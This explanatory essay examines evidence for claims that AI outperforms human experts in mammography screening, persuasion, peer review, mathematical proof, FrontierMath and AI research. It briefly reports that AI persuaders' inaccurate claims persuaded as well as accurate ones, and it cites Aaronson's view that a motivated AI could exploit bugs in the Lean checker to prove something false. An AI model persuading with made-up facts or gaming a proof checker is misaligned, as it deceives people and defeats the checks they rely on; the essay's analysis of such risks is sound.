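The types of cancer are more reassuring. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread, and were more likely to be harmless. About half of those 23 were of the highest grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the predominance of small invasive cancers as a sign of benefit "rather than overdiagnosis". That is plausible for most of them, but small invasive cancers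 can also be overdiagnosed.

PRAIM's results are more concerning. Detection of in situ cancers in the milk ducts rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. The next screening round should help to distinguish between the explanations, because if AI mostly found dangerous cancers early, fewer should then turn up in the AI group.

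### What happens when AI reads alone

MASAI compared screening by AI plus one or two radiologists with screening by two radiologists. Its results support changing the workflow, at least in programmes like Sweden's, but not the claim that AI alone beats the best radiologist. According to AJMC (2026), lead author Jessie Gommers said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload but did not support replacing them.

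The closest prospective test of AI alone is another Swedish study, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and a program each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and radiologists then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. The program flagged 246 of the cancers found and the two radiologists together flagged 250, so the program was non-inferior to the pair. Radiologists still made the final decision to recall, so AI did not run the screening by itself.

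*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that compared two strategies on the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. AI could not recall a woman by itself. The AI strategy cut radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women and failed its non-inferiority test for recalls.

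Direct comparisons with individual radiologists also don't support calling AI superhuman. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a program that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, so about 40 did at least as well as the program. Newer programs may do better. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024) found that AI readers compared well with single radiologists but not with the teams that screening programmes use.

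To support the claim that the program is better than the best radiologists, researchers would have to identify those radiologists by their past results, give them and the program the same new mammograms, and investigate every woman whom either the radiologists or the program flagged.

### Trials of software that keeps changing

MASAI's main result appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled. By then, Transpara had moved from version 1.7 to at least 2.1. Developers can fairly object that such a trial evaluates a product clinics no longer buy.

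In this case the newer version doesn't seem to have made the trial irrelevant, because it performed better on cancers that screening already caught but not on the ones it missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the ones screening missed, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

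PRAIM, by contrast, allowed the software to change. Vara updated it ten times during the study and replaced the underlying AI models three times, without using data from the study. The result is an average over several versions, which is useful to a clinic that will receive updates anyway but doesn't show how well any one version performs.

Keeping the software unchanged would not guarantee the same results in a new clinic. Kelly and colleagues set their program's threshold using images from about 2016, then ran it at London clinics in 2023 without letting it affect care. At the two screening services, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The program still ranked mammograms by risk as well as before, but the researchers had to reset the threshold.

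A new version of a screening system doesn't always need another five-year trial, but it does need checking. Developers can run it on mammograms from a completed trial, where radiologists have already investigated many of the earlier version's flags, and each clinic can monitor its own recall rate. Tests on stored images can't show how radiologists will respond to new kinds of warning, so a new prospective study is needed if an update changes what radiologists see or removes one of the radiologists from the reading process.

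## Persuasion and peer review: when people's judgement is the measure

Researchers measure persuasion and peer review by how people respond, because neither has a physical check like the one for reading mammograms, where a missed cancer usually turns up later whatever the radiologists thought. This works well for persuasion, because its purpose is to change what people think. It works less well for peer review, because reviews are supposed to improve papers, and an editor can like a review that doesn't improve the paper.

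### Four experiments on persuasion

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The team came mainly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and registered its main analyses before collecting data. In the first three experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for the position, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the difference in ratings from the control group, in percentage points.

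The researchers made an unusual effort to find good human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions and four of them world champions. The third group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

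The debaters chose the ten policy issues by vote and had three weeks' notice, and each did about eight hours of paid research. The top four persuaders in each of these groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a per-conversation bonus that grew with their effect relative to the AI's.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
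|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 95% margin on each lead is about 1.5 points either way, so chance doesn't explain any of them. (The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, while the others pool three experiments.)

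Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the averages hid a brilliant individual. Their highest estimate for any person in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person well, so they adjusted each estimate towards the average for that person's group. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

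Debaters usually speak to judges and canvassers usually meet people in person, so neither group's usual work matches the task of persuading people by text. The tournament selected people for this exact task, but only from the general public. Nobody ran a similar tournament among professionals who persuade by text for a living, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

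### Whether speed is part of the skill

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their old conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

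Slowing the AI down made much more difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to about 55 words in 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This tie is better supported than Microsoft's parity in translation, because the interval excludes a gap even half as large as the original lead.

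The likely reason is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

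Whether to equalise speed depends on what the claim is for. A political party considering replacing its online canvassers with AI should look at the unrestricted result, since it would have no reason to slow the program down. Someone who says AI chooses better arguments than a world champion needs the equalised comparison, which shows a tie. Nobody handicaps a chess engine for examining millions of positions a second, but in chess both sides still make one move per turn, whereas a persuader who writes five times as much per message is in effect making several.

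The restriction meant to equalise the two sides changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The researchers also drew the AI's waiting times at random, so it presumably gained nothing from the wait, while a debater could use the time to think. The platform handicapped the humans too, by blocking copying and pasting and by stopping them from typing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser working online could normally paste from a file of prepared answers. An informative further experiment would bring the humans up to the AI's speed, perhaps by giving a team of debaters a library of prepared passages.

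### Donations, and what happened later

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 human fundraisers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

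Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as nearly three times as effective, and these figures give a ratio slightly above three. The ratio compares increases over the control group, not total sums raised. It is imprecise because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence per person is much more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

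This is outcome evidence, because a fundraiser's job is to raise money. But Linch (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may not predict real donations. Linch also guesses that AI is still worse than the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense that includes building relationships and influencing crowds.

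Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, yet there is no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside the studies. That is a good reason to doubt the broad claim, but it doesn't contradict the experiments. The researchers paid people to chat for 14 minutes, whereas a campaign first has to get a stranger to agree to the conversation.

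The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points was statistically significant. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. The experiments tested single text conversations with strangers, so they support a claim only about that setting.

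### The Harvard study of reviews

Before a journal publishes a research paper, other researchers usually review it and suggest changes. King and Worthington (October 2026) claimed in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were now better than expert ones "by every measure we could construct". The human reviews they used came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Specialists in each field choose the reviewers, who are well paid and must write at least a page and a half.

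These reviews make a strong comparator. In a survey, 65 of 74 authors rated the quality of their review as high or very high, and former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen. But the authors rated only the human reviews, so the survey doesn't show which kind they would have found more useful.

*Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study of 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and once with a custom prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The article reports that the AI review with web search won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and that in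 the other two the verdict changed with the order.

An AI judge may favour AI writing, so three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews without knowing who wrote them. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the editors' rate of preferring AI runs from about 70% to 95%, which is well above half but leaves much more uncertainty than the 132 out of 132 result.

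### Why a preference is weaker evidence than an effect

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers measured people's views before and after and compared the change with a control group, so nobody had to decide whether an argument was good. King and Worthington asked judges to compare two documents and say which they preferred. King and Worthington state that they did not measure how much the reviews improved the papers, though improving papers is the purpose of rapidPeer's reviews.

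The editors hadn't read the papers either, so they couldn't check whether a criticism was correct. That is a concern because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a large number of claims impressed people whether or not the claims were true. GPT-5.5 also based its overall verdicts on the reviews alone at first, but it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs when it had the full paper (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

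King and Worthington tested some of the obvious alternative explanations. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead when the comparison used only reviews of similar length, and when the human reviews were rewritten in an AI style. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), which counted how many of the human reviewers' concerns a review also raised, found that length mattered more. AI reviews raised more of these concerns than individual human reviewers did, but most of that advantage disappeared after a correction for length. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right.

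Erz (2026) lists further objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. An AI drew up the criteria for comparing the reviews, and nobody checked them against human-written criteria. The editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, and few of the papers were qualitative. Erz still thinks language models are excellent at reviewing and uses them on his own drafts.

The best evidence in the Harvard study is an audit that compared the reviews' statements about each paper with the paper itself, so it doesn't depend on preference. It found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 for the humans (15.9%). The AI was working without web search. This supports the claim that the AI misreads papers less often than the humans do, though a review could contain no errors and still miss the flaw that ruins the paper.

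Researchers could plant known errors in manuscripts and count how many each reviewer finds. To measure how reviews affect papers, they could randomly assign each paper a human or an AI review, then have specialists who don't know which kind each paper received compare the revised papers with the originals.

### Manheim's argument

Better judges would not solve every problem. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability (And That's A Problem.)* that many tests stop working once a system becomes better than the people who write the reference answers.

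Manheim's main example is chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have tested a program by grading its moves, and for decades the grades would have ranked programs correctly. By the late 1990s the test would have failed, because the moves grandmasters favoured weren't always the ones that won. A program that learned a better move would have lost marks, as systems do on benchmarks with wrong reference answers. In Manheim's case, though, nobody can correct the error as they could a benchmark's answer key, because nobody alive knows the correct answer.

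Manheim's medical examples are more worrying. If a program detects cancers that no radiologist can see, they will look like false alarms. If it recommends a treatment that doctors believe is harmful, they will refuse to give it, and nobody will learn that it would have worked.

The argument has little force against the persuasion experiments, because no expert graded the arguments and a more persuasive system would have changed more minds. It applies partly to the reviews. An editor can recognise a good criticism they could not have thought of, but may reject one that is too advanced to follow.

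One reply is to wait for outcomes, as the screening researchers did when they counted cancers that appeared later. Manheim accepts that this would work for the invisible cancers but doubts anyone would bother to check. Getting outcomes for the rejected treatment is harder, because someone would first have to persuade doctors and an ethics committee to allow a trial.

Another reply is to let systems compete, as chess engines do. Manheim points out that this needs a contest with a clear winner, which medicine doesn't have. Even in Go, where games do have a clear winner, the ring attack on KataGo showed that a ranking based on games between programs can hide a serious weakness.

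### Looking for contradictions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose a test that needs neither a correct answer nor an opponent. The tester finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, and checks whether the system's answers are related in that way too. If *f* is the system and the *x*'s are questions, the rule is

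$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots\big)$$

Here *P* is a relation between the questions, and *Q* is the relation that must then hold between the answers.

The clearest example uses the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. *P* therefore means "one position is a rotation or mirror image of the other", and *Q* means "the evaluations are equal". Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 200,000 random positions of this kind, its rating changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. In each case at least one of the two ratings was badly wrong, and a beginner could tell this without knowing which one. A program that searched for such failures found up to nine times as many.

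Contradictions also put a minimum on a system's error rate. Suppose a medical program receives each of many cases in two wordings and gives incompatible diagnoses for 20% of them. For each of those cases, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, so at least 10% of all its answers are wrong. That refutes a claim of 95% accuracy, even if nobody knows the right diagnosis for any of the cases. To refute a claim that the program is better than specialists, the tester also needs an estimate of how often specialists are wrong, because they contradict themselves too. Leela's mistakes, for instance, cast doubt on whether each of its evaluations can be trusted, but not on the claim that it beats every human at chess.

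Passing the test proves much less, because a system can be consistently wrong. A chess program that rated every position as exactly equal would never contradict itself, but it would be useless. Nobody can check every possible question either, so a system that has passed a million checks may fail the next one. King and Worthington ran a simple consistency check by showing GPT-5.5 each pair of reviews in both orders. Its verdict stayed the same for 132 of 134 pairs, so the order did not determine those verdicts, but GPT-5.5 may still not have chosen the better review.

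## Mathematics: solving what experts could not

Manheim's worry that nobody can grade a system that is better than its graders has much less force in mathematics, because people can check a proof they could never have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, every step in a proof must follow from earlier ones by agreed rules, so checking the proof takes care and patience but not the insight that produced it.

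In November 2026, AI systems helped prove one statement that had been open for 167 years and proved another that had been open for 47 years. Such proofs can support the claim that AI has solved a problem the best experts had failed to solve. The claim that AI solves problems more often than the best experts do also needs evidence about failures.

### How a computer checks a proof

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers usually do this because there are so many steps. Both November results are in Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs that a program can check. Lean's users share a library called Mathlib, whose definitions and theorems human experts have reviewed.

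A proof that has been checked in Lean may establish less than it seems to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning the language, lists four questions to ask first. One is whether the statement in Lean matches the one in words. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, which would expose the mistake. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof even though it established very little.

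OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that it covered more. OpenAI retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate.

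### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes up to *n* is always within roughly √*n* of a known estimate. For *n* = 1 trillion, the estimate would be off by at most roughly 1 million, out of about 37.6 billion primes.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The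 proof is therefore evidence about an expert working with AI, and doesn't show what Claude would have achieved alone.

Other people checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Relying on Sutherland's checks alone would be a concern because he ran them with Anthropic's own Claude Code, but dozens of people compiled the code and several used other checkers.

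They used several checkers because any one of them might have a bug. Past bugs in Lean allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a bug to prove something false. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, partly in response to this worry (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass all these checkers.

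*Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said the proof was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000. Within a week, Anthropic researchers and Claude had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an ordinary computer can build this version in one to two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful machine.

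It's less certain that no human had solved the problem. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says Masullo had shared the work months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If the draft is correct, the Riemann hypothesis is no longer an example of something human experts couldn't prove, though Alpöge and Claude's proof is just as valid.

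### VP ≠ VNP

The second theorem, a cleaner example, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both are sums of a huge number of products. The determinant has a shortcut, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none. VP ≠ VNP means that he was right: the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's width, *n*.

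Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another less than four hours later. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. For some positive constant *c*, Anthropic's proof shows that for large *n* the calculation takes at least

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

steps. The exponent on the right keeps growing with *n*, so the total eventually overtakes *n*², *n*¹⁰ and every other fixed power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the exact difficulty is still unknown. But 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) notes that for over forty years nobody had proved a bound for the permanent that grew faster than about *n*² log *n*.

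The AI also did more of the work. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an internal research version of Claude discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while the company's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's proof came with about 440,000 lines of Lean. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. It also cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, who thinks the work goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

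A proof can also show that experts are wrong, which a test graded against expert opinion cannot do. Many computer scientists expected that two *n*-by-*n* matrices could be multiplied in close to *n*² steps. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this. In late November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is 9/4 rather than 2.

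### Whether the problem was really unsolved

Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems left by Paul Erdős, 14 of which were already in earlier papers. In 2025 OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the answers were already in print. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it is evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than at solving open problems.

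A solution is also stronger evidence against the best experts if they had tried hard to find one. Years of failed work by a specialist are a much better basis for comparison than a problem's age, since a question can stay open for fifty years because only three people ever looked at it. OpenAI's October release included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to solve many optimisation problems even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

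Experts' forecasts also indicate how hard they thought a problem was. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. OpenAI had solved another of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, in September, yet superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that one more would be solved by the end of the year.

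### Why a rate needs a denominator

Suppose an AI system tries 10,000 open problems and solves 1% of them, while a mathematician tries ten over a career and solves three. The system has produced 100 theorems to the mathematician's three, but the mathematician's success rate is thirty times as high. The system could also produce a famous result despite poor odds on each problem. If it has a chance *p* of solving each of *N* problems, independently, its chance of solving at least one is

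$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With one chance in 1,000 on each of 1,000 problems, this comes to 63%.

Total output and cost matter to someone who wants as many new theorems as possible, but choosing between an AI system and a specialist for a particular problem requires the success rate on similar problems. The October release gives only the number of successes, and reported counts differ. Aaronson mentions 372 huge results, Williams 706 significant ones and Xena 722 papers. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the models tried and failed to solve. At least one failure is public. In August, the Chinese science site that carries 张's report ran a headline saying that Anthropic had failed in an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis.

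The human success rate is no easier to find. Mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts, and they tend to choose problems they think they can solve. A fair comparison therefore requires the system and the mathematicians to try the same problems.

### First Proof

First Proof set a fixed list of problems, so failures count as well as successes. In the round reported in June 2026, four AI systems attempted ten research problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published. Anonymous experts in each field graded the answers. Husain's *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* reports that none of the systems matched a top mathematician and that they made factual errors even when told to double-check their references.

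Unpublished problems rule out the most obvious kind of contamination. But the list included only problems that mathematicians had already solved, so human success was guaranteed. Nobody asked one mathematician to attempt all ten, and the solvers had chosen their own problems and presumably worked without a fixed deadline. The test shows that the systems fell short of the standard of published research, but it can't show that they would solve fewer of the ten than a leading mathematician new to the problems. Announcements of AI breakthroughs have the opposite bias, because they cover problems that AI has solved.

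The systems tested were also not the strongest available. They were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups. Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos were absent; the organisers could not verify that either would work without human help. The result is fair evidence about the four systems in June, but weak evidence about the models that produced the November proofs.

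### The human baseline for FrontierMath

The FrontierMath benchmark has 300 questions, some of which challenge even Fields Medalists. In 2025 Epoch AI invited about forty subject experts and exceptional undergraduates to compete at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions and could use the internet, but not AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on the benchmark, answered the same questions.

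| | Score on the 23 questions | Adjusted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| Solved by at least one team | about 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 22% | about 37% |

The model solved five questions, and the teams generally solved between three and six. With so few questions, the 95% margin of error on the model's score is about 17 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish it from the average team's. The 35% figure is too generous to the humans because it counts eight attempts at each question for them and only one for the model. The 19% figure is probably too low because no team had an expert in all four advanced subjects.

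Epoch AI adjusted the human scores to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty, because 70% of the competition questions were at research level, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. The author doubted the result because the same calculation gives o4-mini 37%, when it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same proportion, the corrected scores would be about 15% for an average team and 27% for all eight teams combined.

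The teams also had less than an hour of one person's work per question, even if members split the questions between them. A model that scores 60% on FrontierMath would clearly beat these teams under these conditions, but its margin over specialists with a week per question could be much smaller. Because the test covers questions with known answers, it also provides little evidence of how often the model or the mathematicians would solve an open problem.

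### What the record supports

In July 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models were superhuman at some mathematical tasks. Writing formal proofs is a good example. Williams thinks Alpöge's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written. Much of Alpöge's code was padding, but few if any humans could have produced even the 76,000-line version in a few days. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven specialists in formal proof (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", though that phrase doesn't compare AI with humans.

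AI has now solved at least one mathematical problem that experts could not. The proof of VP ≠ VNP alone would establish this, since experts had worked on the problem for decades and Claude found the proof. Given how quickly the results have come, AI may well prove theorems at a higher rate than the best mathematicians by now, but neither First Proof nor FrontierMath supports that claim.

"Better at mathematics" is a still broader claim, because mathematicians also explain results and decide which questions are worth asking. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only once they can explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves, which will probably take years.

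To test the rate claim, organisers could fix a list of open problems in advance and give AI systems and teams of specialists the same few months to work on them. They would have to publish every failure along with what each side spent. Lean could check most of the answers, so the organisers wouldn't need judges who were better mathematicians than the contestants.

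## Software and AI research: small groups of experts as the comparison

A test suite can check a program much as Lean checks a proof, so programming is one of the easier fields for comparing AI with people. AI research is harder to judge because only part of it is programming. Researchers also have to choose an approach and decide whether their results answer the question. AI systems now outperform small groups of experts on the parts a computer can score, but they have done badly when given a whole research question to answer.

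### What would settle the AI 2027 forecasts

Much of the interest in this comparison comes from forecasts that AI will soon speed up its own development, the best known being the AI 2027 scenario. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that meets two conditions. The company that has it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and those agents must, on average, finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 such engineers could run 15,000 agents, each doing in a day, on average, what takes its best engineer 30 days.

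The agents are clearly meant to be compared with the company's best engineer, but only the company could make the comparison. It would have to time both on the same sample of tasks, then show that 5% of its computing budget is enough to run the required number of agents. Speed is part of the definition, so a system that wrote better code than anyone alive but worked only five times as fast as the best engineer would not qualify.

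*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the scenario's next milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. No company will face that choice. The nearest observable test would be to give AI agents and such a team the same computing power for several months and compare their progress, but a company is unlikely to take AI away from its best researchers for that long just to run a test.

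Forecasting sites need rules that outsiders can apply. Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first general AI system will be announced, which it resolves using a list of fixed tests. The programming test requires the system to solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each. Anyone can check whether a system passes, but passing would show only that it can solve job-interview problems.

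Evidence on the AI 2027 milestones comes mostly from inside the companies. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They changed their forecasts after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate describes people working with AI, so it doesn't show what the AI could do without them. Outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers,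 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### TasteVal's comparison with 24 experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a narrower skill that they could measure directly: choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight machine-learning tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them private to prevent contamination. They recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task.

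The person or model being tested only described experiments. The same separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results in every run, so coding skill did not affect the comparison. Each side had 40 hours of computing time on one H100 data-centre chip and an overall limit of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

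The main measure is a ratio of computing time:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{time the best expert attempt needed to reach a score}}{\text{time the model needed to reach the same score}}$$

The score in question is the worse of the two final scores. If an expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

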